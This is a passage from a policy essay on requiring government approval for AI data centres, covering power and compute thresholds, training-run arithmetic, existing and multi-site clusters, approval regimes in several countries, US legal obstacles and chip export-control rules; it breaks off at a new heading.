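The law also has to specify whether its megawatt threshold covers only computing equipment or the whole site. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 20 megawatts of computing equipment is about 14,000 H100s. If the 20 megawatts also has to cover cooling and electrical losses, the site can hold only about 10,500. Outsiders' estimates of a site's power are too rough to settle cases near the threshold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) says that about 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site it estimates at 20 megawatts could easily be 15 or 27.

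A limit on the number of chips would treat 10,000 Rubins like 10,000 H100s, although the Rubins are at least four times as fast.

Computing speed is closer to what a regulator cares about, but it depends on the number format. At their listed speeds, 8,000 Rubin chips perform 3.2 × 10^19 operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 1.4 × 10^20 on 8-bit numbers. If the limit were 10^20 operations per second and the law didn't name a format, lawyers could dispute whether the building needed approval.

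A test of network speed would pick out sites where many chips can work on one job. The 2023 US executive order set its threshold at 100 gigabits per second, which might exclude an older server farm that hosts websites. That threshold would exclude hardly any modern AI data centre, since a Rubin chip's connection to the network outside its rack is many times faster. A much higher threshold would exclude sites that only run models to answer customers' questions, because they need less communication between racks.

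The most sensible rule would probably require approval for any site that exceeds either a limit on power or a limit on computing speed in a named number format. The power limit would be hard to dispute, and the speed limit would account for better chips.

### What a site can train in 90 days

Suppose a training run lasts 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, and each H100 delivers 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second at 40% utilisation. With 20 megawatts of computing equipment, a developer could do about 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP in that time. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 45 megawatts, and a gigawatt of H100s could finish it in about four days. If the power also has to cover cooling, 20 megawatts would allow about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and the larger run would need about 61 megawatts for 90 days or a gigawatt for about five and a half days.

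A 20-megawatt site, the limit in Sanders's moratorium bill, can power and cool 8,000 of the current Rubin chips, which could do almost exactly 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. That amount of computation happens to be California's threshold for frontier models. A one-gigawatt site of Rubins could finish the same training run in 43 hours.

The table gives the site power needed to complete runs of various sizes in 90 days. The last row is Vladimir Nesov's guess, from a reply to backslashN, about the large model whose pretraining Anthropic has postponed until January 2027.

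| Training run | FLOP | H100 site | Rubin site |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU threshold | 10^25 | 6 MW | 2 MW |
| Worked example | 2.4 × 10^25 | 15 MW | 5 MW |
| California threshold | 10^26 | 61 MW | 20 MW |
| Grok 4 (estimate) | 5 × 10^26 | 305 MW | 100 MW |
| GPT-6 Astra (estimate) | 9.4 × 10^26 | 574 MW | 189 MW |
| Anthropic's next large model (guess) | 1.5 × 10^27 | 916 MW | 301 MW |

A 100-megawatt limit would cover a site built for a run like GPT-6 Astra's, but not one built only to train a typical Claude model of 2026, since most of those took less than 10^26 FLOP. A one-gigawatt limit would not cover a site built for any run in the table. Developers could also stay under the 100-megawatt limit by training more slowly. GPT-6 Astra's run would need only about 95 megawatts if spread over 180 days, and training with 8-bit numbers would reduce the power needed further.

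These are minimum sizes for a site used only for one training run. Companies build much larger sites because they also run experiments and serve customers, so a limit of 100 or 200 megawatts would reach a good deal of training that could fit on a smaller site. That wider reach depends on the companies' commercial plans, though, and a developer with few customers might not need a large site.

### Thresholds in past and proposed rules

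President Biden's order of October 2023, since revoked, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, or above 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Clusters above 10^20 operations per second also had to be reported. The order did not require anyone to get permission to build or train.

The two main thresholds didn't match very well. At 40% utilisation, a cluster with a speed of exactly 10^20 operations per second would take 29 days to perform 10^26 operations. A cluster a third as fast could perform them within 90 days, and the cluster itself would not have had to be reported. The developer would still have had to report the run.

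*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI, four of which specify thresholds:

| Proposal | Would ban training above | Would regulate training above | Would ban clusters above | Would regulate clusters above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP | No figure | 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure | No figure |
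| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP per second | 10^17 FLOP per second |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second | 10^18 FLOP per second |

Rubin chips need about 6 megawatts to perform 10^19 FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers, and about 63 megawatts to perform 10^20. A ban on clusters above either speed would therefore rule out all of today's largest sites.

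The limits on speed also determine how long a company would need to reach the limit on training. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at Aguirre's maximum would take 289 days to perform 10^27 FLOP, while one at the *Narrow Path* maximum would take almost eight years. A government that chose the lower speed could worry much less about missing a training run, because a run that broke the ban would take so long. But it would also be banning almost every sizeable commercial AI data centre.

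### Whether a fixed threshold can last

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) defend compute thresholds as a first filter because training compute is related to what a model can do, a developer can estimate it before the run begins, and outsiders can check it. A model above the threshold would get further scrutiny, such as tests and a risk assessment, to help decide which safeguards it needed. They also want regulators to update the threshold as the technology changes and to combine it with other measures.

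Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, calls compute thresholds shortsighted. As Ansari summarises her argument, more training compute doesn't reliably mean more risk, the relationship keeps changing, and thresholds ignore improvements people make when they use a model. Ansari partly agrees with her, and thinks thresholds are useful for finding models that may be dangerous but are not enough by themselves.

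I think Hooker's objection is stronger against a threshold for buildings than against one for models. Heim and Koessler rely on tests to correct the first filter's mistakes, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a building has no model to test. With models, the European Commission can also add a dangerous one to its list even if it took less than 10^25 FLOP to train. A regulator may never review a data centre that is below the threshold when it is built, and imposing conditions later would be much harder.

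Experts disagree on which way to move the thresholds. According to Ansari, Erben and colleagues recommend raising the EU's to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it regularly. Anthropic supported 10^26 FLOP as a starting point when California was drafting SB 53, but since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 FLOP for large developers. Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, said in December that the higher figure could miss some capable models, and that relying on it alone had meant that regulation didn't cover the Hugging Face incident (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. This makes the recommendation a little more credible, since companies don't often ask for rules that would burden them most.

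The main argument for raising the threshold is the number of models that will exceed it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028. Epoch AI similarly concludes that regulators will have to handle a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. The argument for lowering the threshold is that each FLOP achieves more every year. Both arguments are correct, and the choice depends on whether a regulator wants to supervise only the leading models, which requires raising the threshold over time, or every model above a fixed level of danger, which requires lowering it.

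For data centres, these two aims would quickly lead to very different limits. Suppose that a model trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is just dangerous enough to need oversight. The next table gives the power a site would need to train an equally capable model in 90 days, if it still used Rubin chips:

| Year | Methods improve 2.5-fold a year | Methods improve sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 20 MW | 20 MW |
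| 2027 | 8 MW | 3.3 MW |
| 2028 | 3.2 MW | 0.6 MW |
| 2029 | 1.3 MW | 0.1 MW |

Better chips would reduce these figures further. In an older forecast, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated that better methods and hardware together would cut the cost of training a model of a given capability about 1,000-fold in five years, or fourfold a year. Meanwhile, according to Epoch AI, the power of the largest single data centre has been doubling every ten months, or growing 2.3-fold a year.

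By 2029, a limit designed to cover every model as capable as today's could apply to a few racks in an office building, where requiring approval before construction would make little sense. A limit designed for the largest projects could stay in the hundreds of megawatts or rise. It would remain practical, but other rules would have to deal with today's dangerous capabilities.

A law could include a timetable or formula for changing the limit. Ansari notes that the EU's AI Act allows its threshold to change but has no automatic formula. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a 12-month period instead of an amount of compute to decide which systems need audits, but acknowledges that this has problems too. Builders need more certainty than auditors do, so it would be reasonable to hold them to the limit in force on the day they apply for approval.

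### Sites that already exist

A rule that covered only new sites would leave out the large amount of computing power already installed. Epoch AI estimates that the largest site, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the equivalent of 1.475 million H100s and draws 1,246 megawatts before cooling. If the whole site could work on one job at the usual 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second for each H100, it would perform 10^26 FLOP in two days and match GPT-6 Astra's training compute in 18 days.

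How much the exemption matters depends on the rule's aim. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If the total stock grows at the same rate, today's chips will make up 40% of it in a year and 16% in two years. A company that relied on exempt sites would fall behind, so the exemption would do little harm to a rule meant to influence who leads in AI. But it would defeat any attempt to prevent training runs above a fixed size. The world already had the equivalent of over 15 million H100s in January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026), and less than 1% of them could have performed 10^26 FLOP in three weeks.

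Owners can also expand existing sites. xAI took 92 days to double Colossus 1, also in Memphis, to 200,000 chips, according to its *Our gigafactory of compute*. Epoch AI estimates that the site reached the equivalent of 280,000 H100s in July 2025, less than a year after it opened with 100,000. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, grew from the equivalent of 300,000 H100s to an expected 820,000 in the year to June 2026. A regulator who reviewed only the original buildings would have missed most of the computing power at each site.

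Replacing a site's chips can also make it more powerful without any construction. The moratorium bill would ban such upgrades, but a permanent approval system could ignore repairs and require a new review when a site's total computing speed rose by, say, a quarter. Buying enough new chips would then lead to a review even if the builder had no reason to contact the planning office.

Large projects also grow in stages. Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had computing power equivalent to 450,000 H100s in April 2026. Epoch AI expects the equivalent of 890,000 by February 2027, and 2,263 megawatts of computing equipment when Microsoft finishes the site in 2028. Approving the whole plan at once would suit lenders, but the regulator would lose most of its influence before the first hall opened. If it approved each stage separately, it could check how tenants had used the earlier halls before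 allowing more. Approval in stages seems better for safety, and builders would still know the conditions for each stage before paying for it.

The regulator would also need a way to find medium-sized sites. In September, Epoch AI's database covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute, so more than half was at sites outside the database. Epoch AI says that data centres using less than 100 megawatts are harder to find and can together use a lot of power. For sites between 20 and 100 megawatts, a legal duty to register would probably be more reliable than satellite images.

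### Training across several sites

Developers have commercial reasons to train one model at several sites, since a region's grid may not be able to supply enough power for a single enormous site. In 2025 Sevilla and Troynikov, of Epoch AI, concluded that a network of 23 large data centres, with 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable and a total power draw of 10 gigawatts, was technically feasible. At Epoch AI's average cost for a data centre, it would cost well over $300 billion. Filled with Rubins, it could perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days if distance caused no loss of efficiency, which is more than 50 times the estimate for GPT-6 Astra.

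All 23 sites would still need approval under a limit of 100 or 200 megawatts, because they would average about 435 megawatts each. But an official who reviewed one site on its own could badly underestimate the project. To prevent this, applicants would have to disclose any fast links to other data centres, and one regulator would have to consider the linked sites together, which is easier if they are all in one country.

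Projects that link computers over the ordinary internet have been far smaller. Covenant-72B, a model from 2026, has 72 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, training a model of that size takes about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is about 1/40 of the worked example and 1/1,500 of the estimate for GPT-6 Astra. On H100s in a single data centre, it would take about 430,000 chip-hours, or around $1 million at $2.50 an hour. Training over slow connections is less efficient, so the real cost would be higher. A university or a small company could easily afford a project of this size, but it would not be able to compete with the leading developers.

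But distributed training methods are improving, and Rahman (2026) concludes in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that they could let a determined developer avoid rules that apply only to large clusters. He recommends that governments require registration of clusters above set limits on computing speed, memory or both. Including memory is useful because a large model needs a lot of it, however fast the chips are.

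Registration would cover many sites too small for a full review, and it would burden their owners much less than waiting for a permit. But it would become more intrusive as the size threshold fell. A register of sites above a few megawatts would mostly list companies, while one that began at 16 H100s would include university departments and perhaps some hobbyists. *The Closing Window* acknowledges this drawback when it discusses lowering the maximum size of unmonitored clusters. It also suggests that internet providers or intelligence agencies could look for hidden training operations. Such searches would affect many people who have nothing to do with AI, so a government should need strong evidence of a threat before using them.

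### Capability from inference and reinforcement learning

A model can often solve harder problems if it writes a longer chain of reasoning, makes several attempts or works as an agent that uses other software. These methods all use extra compute after training. Ansari found that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and Britain's voluntary approach all ignored this extra compute. *Frontier AI Auditing* uses pretraining compute as its example of how a measure can go wrong, because reinforcement learning and extra inference have become more important since regulators chose that measure.

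Ansari suggests that a capability which needs 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that spends more compute on each answer. These figures are illustrative, and more thinking doesn't help equally with every task. At 20 tokens per parameter, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP has about 90 billion parameters. Writing a million tokens of reasoning then takes 2 × (9 × 10^10) × 10^6 = 1.8 × 10^17 FLOP. The model could do this more than 500 million times before the extra inference used as much compute as the smaller training run saved.

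That trade is expensive for a popular chatbot but extremely good for somebody who wants to solve a few thousand difficult problems, such as finding weaknesses in important software. A threshold based on training compute is therefore least reliable for the kind of concentrated misuse that worries many supporters of regulation.

A rule based on a site's capacity doesn't have quite the same weakness, because a 20-megawatt limit applies whether the chips train a model or run one. If 8,000 Rubins ran the 200-billion-parameter model from the worked example at 40% utilisation, they could produce 32 million tokens per second. Chips often have to wait for memory when they generate text, so a tenth of that is a safer figure. At that lower rate, the site could run 64,000 AI agents at once, each generating 50 tokens per second. If the agents were good enough to do AI research, the site would be a matter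 for a safety regulator even if it never trained a model.

Governments could easily give up this advantage by exempting "inference centres" from approval. The owner of an exempt centre could switch its chips to training later. A company that uses reinforcement learning can also generate the answers at one site and update the model at another, and an official who classified data centres by purpose would have to decide which of the two sites was doing the training. The exemption would still be popular with cloud companies, and it would sound reasonable because answering customers' questions seems less dangerous than training a frontier model.

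A rule based on size alone would also cover many sites that no frontier developer uses. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that all the leading developers together, including those inside Google and Meta, probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. A large share of the applications would therefore come from companies that run other people's models or use AI for advertising and recommendations. The regulator could spare most of these companies a long review by deciding quickly on sites with no frontier developer as a tenant, provided the owner had to apply again before one moved in.

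### Slowing or exposing the largest projects

Despite these gaps, an approval rule would reach the companies most likely to build something new and dangerous, because the best models still tend to come from developers with enormous numbers of chips. An approval threshold in the low hundreds of megawatts would cover the sites where those developers plan to expand. The rule would not stop others from reproducing today's models, so it should be judged mainly by how much it slows the leading developers and how much the government learns about them.

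The slowdown could be considerable if officials held back many sites at once. Suppose a one-year delay left a developer with 40% of the research compute it would otherwise have had, in line with the 2.5-fold growth in chip sales. In the model Tadepalli uses, the developer's progress would slow to 0.4^0.45, or 66%, of the expected pace if research labour stayed the same. Refusing a single site would have a much smaller effect, because the developer could rent compute elsewhere. The effect would also shrink if AI systems found better methods without many experiments. McCandlish expects progress to speed up as AI takes on more of this research, even if training runs hardly grow, and wants regulators to measure that speed as well as the size of each run.

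Getting information about the largest projects looks easier than slowing them, and the regulator wouldn't have to refuse any applications. Epoch AI already publishes the location and approximate power of many sites, so the government would learn little from the existence of an application and more from the names in it. In June, Epoch AI expected a data centre at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, built by the property company QTS, to have the most computing power of any in the world in November 2027, equivalent to 3.5 million H100s. Epoch AI's table lists no owner or user for the chips. An approval rule could require QTS to identify both before the site opened, and the user to say what it planned to train.

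That information would be most valuable if it gave governments time to prepare. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, had reached the level in cybersecurity that closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. If that gap holds, a government that knew what the leading developers were training would have at least half a year to fix vulnerable systems before similar abilities became widely available. It would have less warning if the first dangerous model came from a training run small enough to fit in an unregistered data centre. The runs for most of this year's Claude models were already close to that size.

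## Whether governments have the power, and whether builders would go elsewhere

Governments already turn data centres away, and at least one decides based on what the chips are for. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, told parliament in February 2026 that for almost two years his government had "limited the entry of new data centres that are not related to AI", EdgeProp reports. Projects that promised progress in AI were "easily approved". The policy shows that officials can make a builder's declared use a condition of approval, though supporters of safety approval would want AI sites to face closer scrutiny rather than easier entry.

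### What governments already approve

Malaysia adopted the policy because of pressure on its power grid and water supply, according to Southeast Asia Infra. The government formed a Data Centre Task Force in February 2025, and 27 projects worth RM225.97 billion have since been approved under it (The Star, *27 data centre projects worth RM225.97bil approved under task force*, 2026). Builders had secured 12.3 gigawatts of electricity supply by August 2026, although the government expects data centres to need at most 8.39 gigawatts in 2030 (The Star, *12.3GW energy capacity approved for data centres as of August, Parliament told*, 2026).

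Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet. Astro Awani's *Projek pusat data di Semenanjung catat pelaburan diluluskan RM368.39 bilion* reports that four of the 60 approved projects in Peninsular Malaysia are operating, 13 are under construction and 43 are still being planned. So for most sites, nobody can yet compare the declared use with the actual use.

Operators that break their energy and water commitments lose their investment incentives, according to The Star's *Data centres must meet efficiency commitments or lose out on incentives* (2026). The Malaysian government doesn't seem to have announced a similar penalty for breaking a promise about AI. It also may not know who is using the chips. The New York Times reported that the company Speedmatrix operated NVIDIA chips for China's Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, the state next to Singapore. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over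 US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) reports that the country is preparing to warn operators about companies on American blacklists.

Singapore has much less land and power to spare, so it makes companies compete for approval to build data centres. It stopped approving new ones in 2019. When it resumed in 2022, two national agencies offered a fixed amount of capacity and judged the bids on energy efficiency and economic benefit. In 2023 they divided about 80 megawatts among four winners, one of them a consortium that included ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. A second round, for at least 200 megawatts, opened in December 2025. A safety regulator could copy this design, because companies bidding for scarce capacity have a reason to offer more than the rules require, for example by giving access to outside evaluators.

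Australia relies on persuasion. In March 2026 its government published five expectations for data centre developers, covering the national interest, the energy transition, water, skills and research. *Regulating the data centre boom* (Boulougouris, Earl and colleagues, 2026) explains that these create no new law but are likely to influence how officials assess large projects. The government is applying the expectations through agreements with individual companies, and Anthropic signed the first on 1 April. Anthropic rents nearly all its computing capacity, so Australia is already negotiating with a likely tenant as well as with builders.

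Approvals still come from Australian states, local councils and federal agencies. In New South Wales, an authority set up to speed large investments has endorsed projects worth A$51.9 billion. It declined to endorse about A$40 billion more that it considered too speculative or poorly prepared (Tarre, 2026, *Australia tightens data centre scrutiny amid AI boom*). The federal government has also proposed stronger powers to direct the owners of critical infrastructure on security. Unlike most planning rules, those powers would apply after a site opened, but they concern threats to the site, not the AI work done there.

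Builders of large data centres in England have been able to choose between local and national consent since January 2026. The national route treats the site as a "nationally significant infrastructure project", and the secretary of state decides. Pinsent Masons' *UK data centres approved by parliament as ‘nationally significant infrastructure projects’* lists what the minister would consider, including energy, water, noise, waste and location. The government expects only a few very large projects to use this route. It promised a draft policy by mid-February that would settle questions such as size, but had not begun the consultation by June, according to Osborne Clarke's *Planning, AI and cyber rule changes bring new risks* (2026). The first applicant wants to build a £2 billion site in Buckinghamshire that might run on gas.

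Britain would probably need a new law to require safety approval. A condition on ordinary planning permission has to serve a planning purpose, and a duty to report training runs almost certainly doesn't. Ministers have more freedom on the national route, where they can consider any matter they think important and relevant, but nobody has tested whether this includes the dangers of an AI model.

China's central government has the most direct control. Since 2022 it has set efficiency limits for new data centres and steered them towards eight regional hubs, half of which are inland, where power is cheaper. The Huawei site at Horinger is in one of these hubs. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres and told projects less than 30% complete to remove any they had installed. Companies also have to register public AI services and assess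 their security. China therefore reviews both sites and models, but it hasn't announced any rule making a site's approval depend on the safety of the models trained there.

None of these five governments appears to check which models a data centre trains:

| | Who decides | Main criteria | Result so far | Follow-up after opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | National government, through a task force | Link to AI, power, water | 27 approvals since February 2025 | Energy and water commitments |
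| Singapore | Two national agencies | Efficiency, economic benefit | About 80 MW for four winners in 2023 | Mainly energy performance |
| Australia | States, councils and federal agencies | Planning rules, plus five national expectations | A$40 billion of projects not endorsed in New South Wales | Varies by state and agreement |
| Britain | Councils, or a minister if the builder asks | Planning and environmental effects | First national case undecided in June 2026 | Planning conditions, with cyber-security duties to follow |
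| China | Central planners and provinces | Location, efficiency, Chinese chips | Building concentrated in eight hubs | Energy use, with a separate review of AI services |

### Who decides in the United States

American builders usually need consent from a city or county first, because zoning is a local power. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* reports that on 3 November 2026 voters sided against data centres in nearly all of the 41 local ballot measures that CNBC counted in ten states. The industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, according to Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water and air pollution.

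So local governments can refuse new data centres, and voters want them to. But these votes had little to do with AI safety, and the next county may welcome a data centre that a town turned down.

States control much of the electricity supply. In 2025 Ohio's utility regulator required large new data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the electricity they reserve, even if they use less. A Texas law of the same year lets the grid operator cut off new sites of 75 megawatts or more in an emergency, such as a winter storm. That could interrupt a frontier training run, but no American official has comparable authority to interrupt one because the model is dangerous.

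The federal government regulates pollution, wholesale electricity and transmission between states. It also reviews foreign purchases of American companies on national-security grounds, and Boulougouris and colleagues say that these reviews have become stricter about Chinese and Russian investors in data centres. They are the nearest thing to an existing federal security approval, but they apply only to foreign buyers, so an American company that builds its own data centre doesn't need one.

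President Biden's January 2025 order came closest to a federal safety approval. It made leases of federal land conditional on security standards and model evaluations, and directed the Defense and Energy departments to find the land and choose private builders through a competition. The builders would pay the full cost, supply enough clean power and work with the government's AI Safety Institute on the evaluations.

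This legal design was clever because a landlord can ask for much more in a lease than a regulator can demand from a private owner, but it was also easy to undo. Trump revoked the order in July 2025 but kept the idea of using federal land, and the Energy Department named four sites the next day. A later president could restore the testing conditions just as quickly, but they would apply only to new leases, which no company would have to sign.

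### How courts might treat a federal safety approval

A president would need authority from Congress to require approval for data centres on private land. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* (2024), from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, examines laws an administration might try to use. One is the Defense Production Act, which Biden used as the basis for the reporting duties in his 2023 order. The act is a reasonable basis for asking companies questions, but a much weaker one for stopping them from building.

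The Supreme Court has made it harder for agencies to stretch existing laws in this way. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it ruled that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. A veto over new AI data centres would surely be such a decision. Since *Loper Bright* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law.

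If Congress passed a clear law, its power to regulate interstate commerce would very probably be enough to support it, since data centres sell services across state lines. But Congress couldn't make county planning officers carry out the review, because *Printz v. United States* (1997) bars it from ordering local officials to run a federal programme. It would have to pay for a federal agency with its own experts. Federal approval also wouldn't oblige a county to accept the site unless Congress overrode local zoning, as it has for interstate gas pipelines.

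Free speech is the least predictable issue. Courts have treated computer code as speech in some cases, and a developer could argue that refusing it a data centre stops it from publishing. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983) the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, so a burden on the physical means of speech can be unconstitutional. But in *Arcara v. Cloud Books* (1986) it let New York close a bookshop that was being used for prostitution, because the law was not aimed at bookselling.

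Safety approval lies between those cases. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Models* (2024) that a model's parameters don't deserve protection as speech in themselves. If courts agree, an approval condition about theft or dangerous biological capabilities should survive a legal challenge, but a regulator who refused a site because of a chatbot's political opinions would deserve to lose in court.

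Inspections would raise another legal problem. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court held that hotels must have a chance to challenge a demand for their guest records before police can punish them for refusing. It noted that it had recognised only four industries, including firearms and mining, as regulated closely enough for officials to search without a warrant. Data centres aren't among them, so a regulator who wanted a cloud company's customer logs would probably need a warrant or have to give the company a chance to seek a quick review first. This would slow surprise visits more than routine audits.

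Under property law, governments are less likely to owe compensation if they act before a data centre is built. In *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002), the Supreme Court decided that a 32-month halt on building around Lake Tahoe didn't automatically entitle landowners to compensation. An owner forced to switch off a finished site would have a stronger claim, because courts consider the money lost and what the owner could reasonably have expected. That claim would be considerably weaker if the owner had accepted the regulator's conditions before building.

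A carefully written law seems able to survive all of these objections. But they make it much harder for a president to impose similar rules without Congress, or for Congress to leave all the important decisions to an agency.

### What ties a data centre to a country

A builder who dislikes a country's conditions may be able to build abroad, and the largest developers already do. OpenAI has launched Stargate projects in the United Arab Emirates, Norway, Britain, Argentina and South Korea, among other countries. It paused the British project amid uncertainty over copyright reform, according to Osborne Clarke. This is some evidence that regulation affects where companies build, even when it concerns training data rather than data centres.

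Customers' locations hardly restrict where companies can build data centres, since a signal from Johor to California takes only around 70 milliseconds through a straight fibre. Location matters even less for training, which needs less contact with users. However, some customers want their data kept in their own country, and Australia requires this for its most sensitive government data.

Power is harder to move because grid connections and turbines are scarce in most countries. A company that loses a site with a gigawatt of power can't expect to find another gigawatt abroad. A developer who wants to train a model next year will therefore accept quite expensive conditions at a site that already has power, while one choosing where to build in 2030 has many more options.

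Security concerns also limit relocation. A company with a valuable model has to trust the host government not to steal it and neighbouring countries not to attack the data centre. Several of the largest foreign projects are planned in the Gulf, where the conflict has led insurers to look closely at how their war exclusions would apply. An American developer may well prefer strict regulation in Texas to cheap power in a region exposed to missile attacks.

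Singapore offers the best evidence of what happens when a government restricts construction. During and after its pause, builders poured money into Johor, just across the strait. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026), from a body that monitors East Asian economies, gives the capacity of Malaysia's main regions:

| | Existing sites | Existing capacity | Future sites | Future capacity |
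|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johor | 12 | 396.9 MW | 28 | 898.7 MW |
| Klang Valley, around Kuala Lumpur | 37 | 107 MW | 28 | 378.5 MW |
| Rest of Malaysia | 5 | 1.0 MW | 5 | 35.8 MW |

Johor has 79% of the existing capacity in under a quarter of the sites. Companies built there partly because Singapore paused new data centres, but also because Johor has cheaper land and Chinese companies wanted to rent American chips outside China. Still, the largest builders, which are the ones a safety rule is aimed at, seem to have been the most willing to move. AMRO thinks Singapore's current conditions may suit some smaller operators but make less economic sense for the giant cloud companies, so they don't threaten Johor's plans.

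Restrictions don't always make builders go elsewhere. After Ireland's grid operator effectively stopped new connections around Dublin in 2021, some builders arranged to connect to the gas network and generate their own electricity. A safety approval would be harder to avoid this way because it would apply whatever the source of power.

Moving abroad also wouldn't free a developer from laws that apply to the company itself. The United States could require Anthropic or OpenAI to report training runs in Norway as easily as in Texas. A rule that applied only to data centres in the United States would be much easier to avoid, which is another reason to put some of the duties on the developer.

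### Export licences as approval of foreign data centres

The United States already decides which foreign data centres can have the best chips. Nearly all of these chips contain American technology, so American law lets the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) control their export, their resale from one foreign country to another, and their transfer within a foreign country. A builder in Malaysia with land, power and the Malaysian government's approval can still be unable to open a useful AI site without an American licence.

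In January 2025 the Biden administration tried to turn this power into a worldwide system with BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Eighteen close allies could have bought chips fairly freely. Most other countries would each have been limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s over three years, with exceptions for companies that met American security standards. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, a trade law firm, a company from the United States or certain allied countries could have obtained a single authorisation to build data centres almost anywhere except in countries under an arms embargo. It would have had to keep at least three quarters of its AI computing power in the United States and the close allies.

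The diffusion rule also restricted exports of the parameters of some advanced unpublished models. It would have been the closest thing yet to a global approval system for AI data centres, though its main purpose was to keep American technology from adversaries. After protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce the rule, and formally withdrew most of it in November 2026.

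In January 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began reviewing exports to China of NVIDIA's H200 (a relative of the H100 with more memory) and weaker chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment. The buyer has to check its customers' identities and prevent unauthorised remote use. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the number sold for use in the United States, and the exporter has to list remote users from China and seven other places.

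The second rule, in force since 19 November 2026, closes a loophole that let Chinese companies legally rent American chips in other countries even when they couldn't buy them. BIS (2026) describes the aim as preventing companies from getting round existing restrictions "through remote computing arrangements". Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.

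Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's score is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The H100 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second without sparsity, so it scores 1,979 × 8 = 15,832, and

12,000,000 / 15,832 ≈ 758

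H100s are enough to reach the limit. They would draw about 1.4 megawatts with cooling and could perform 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP in 90 days, a tenth of the compute in the worked example. About 86 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips, slightly more than one rack, would also be enough. The US government therefore reviews some foreign sites far smaller than the 20-megawatt ones in Sanders's moratorium bill, if their customers are Chinese.

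The November rule also deals with several weaknesses of a building permit. It counts chips together across linked data centres that work as one. It applies to sites that start serving Chinese companies after they open. It also covers existing sites, whose owners have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future supplies. A domestic safety regulator could copy all of these features.

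Another provision requires licences to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, whoever the site's customers are. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files regular reports, which Stan (2026) describes as monthly in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. To keep American developers from escaping a domestic safety rule, a government could make this exemption depend on the same safeguards they had to meet at home.

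BIS made both rules without consulting the public first, because Congress exempted export controls from that requirement. As a result, the president can, within days, regulate who uses a data centre in Johor, but would need a new law to do the same in Ohio. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that Chinese companies can even build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad.

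The effects abroad came quickly. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that NVIDIA told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans, and that data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. The Star's *Potential US curb damper on DC boom* (2026) had warned that projects dependent on Chinese demand were the most exposed. Even though Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, its government told operators to comply with the US rules, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). These are early reports, and shipments may resume once companies get licences. Still, Washington seems to have gained more influence over Malaysian sites through chip supply in a few weeks than most planning systems have over sites in their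 own countries.

### How well the licences work

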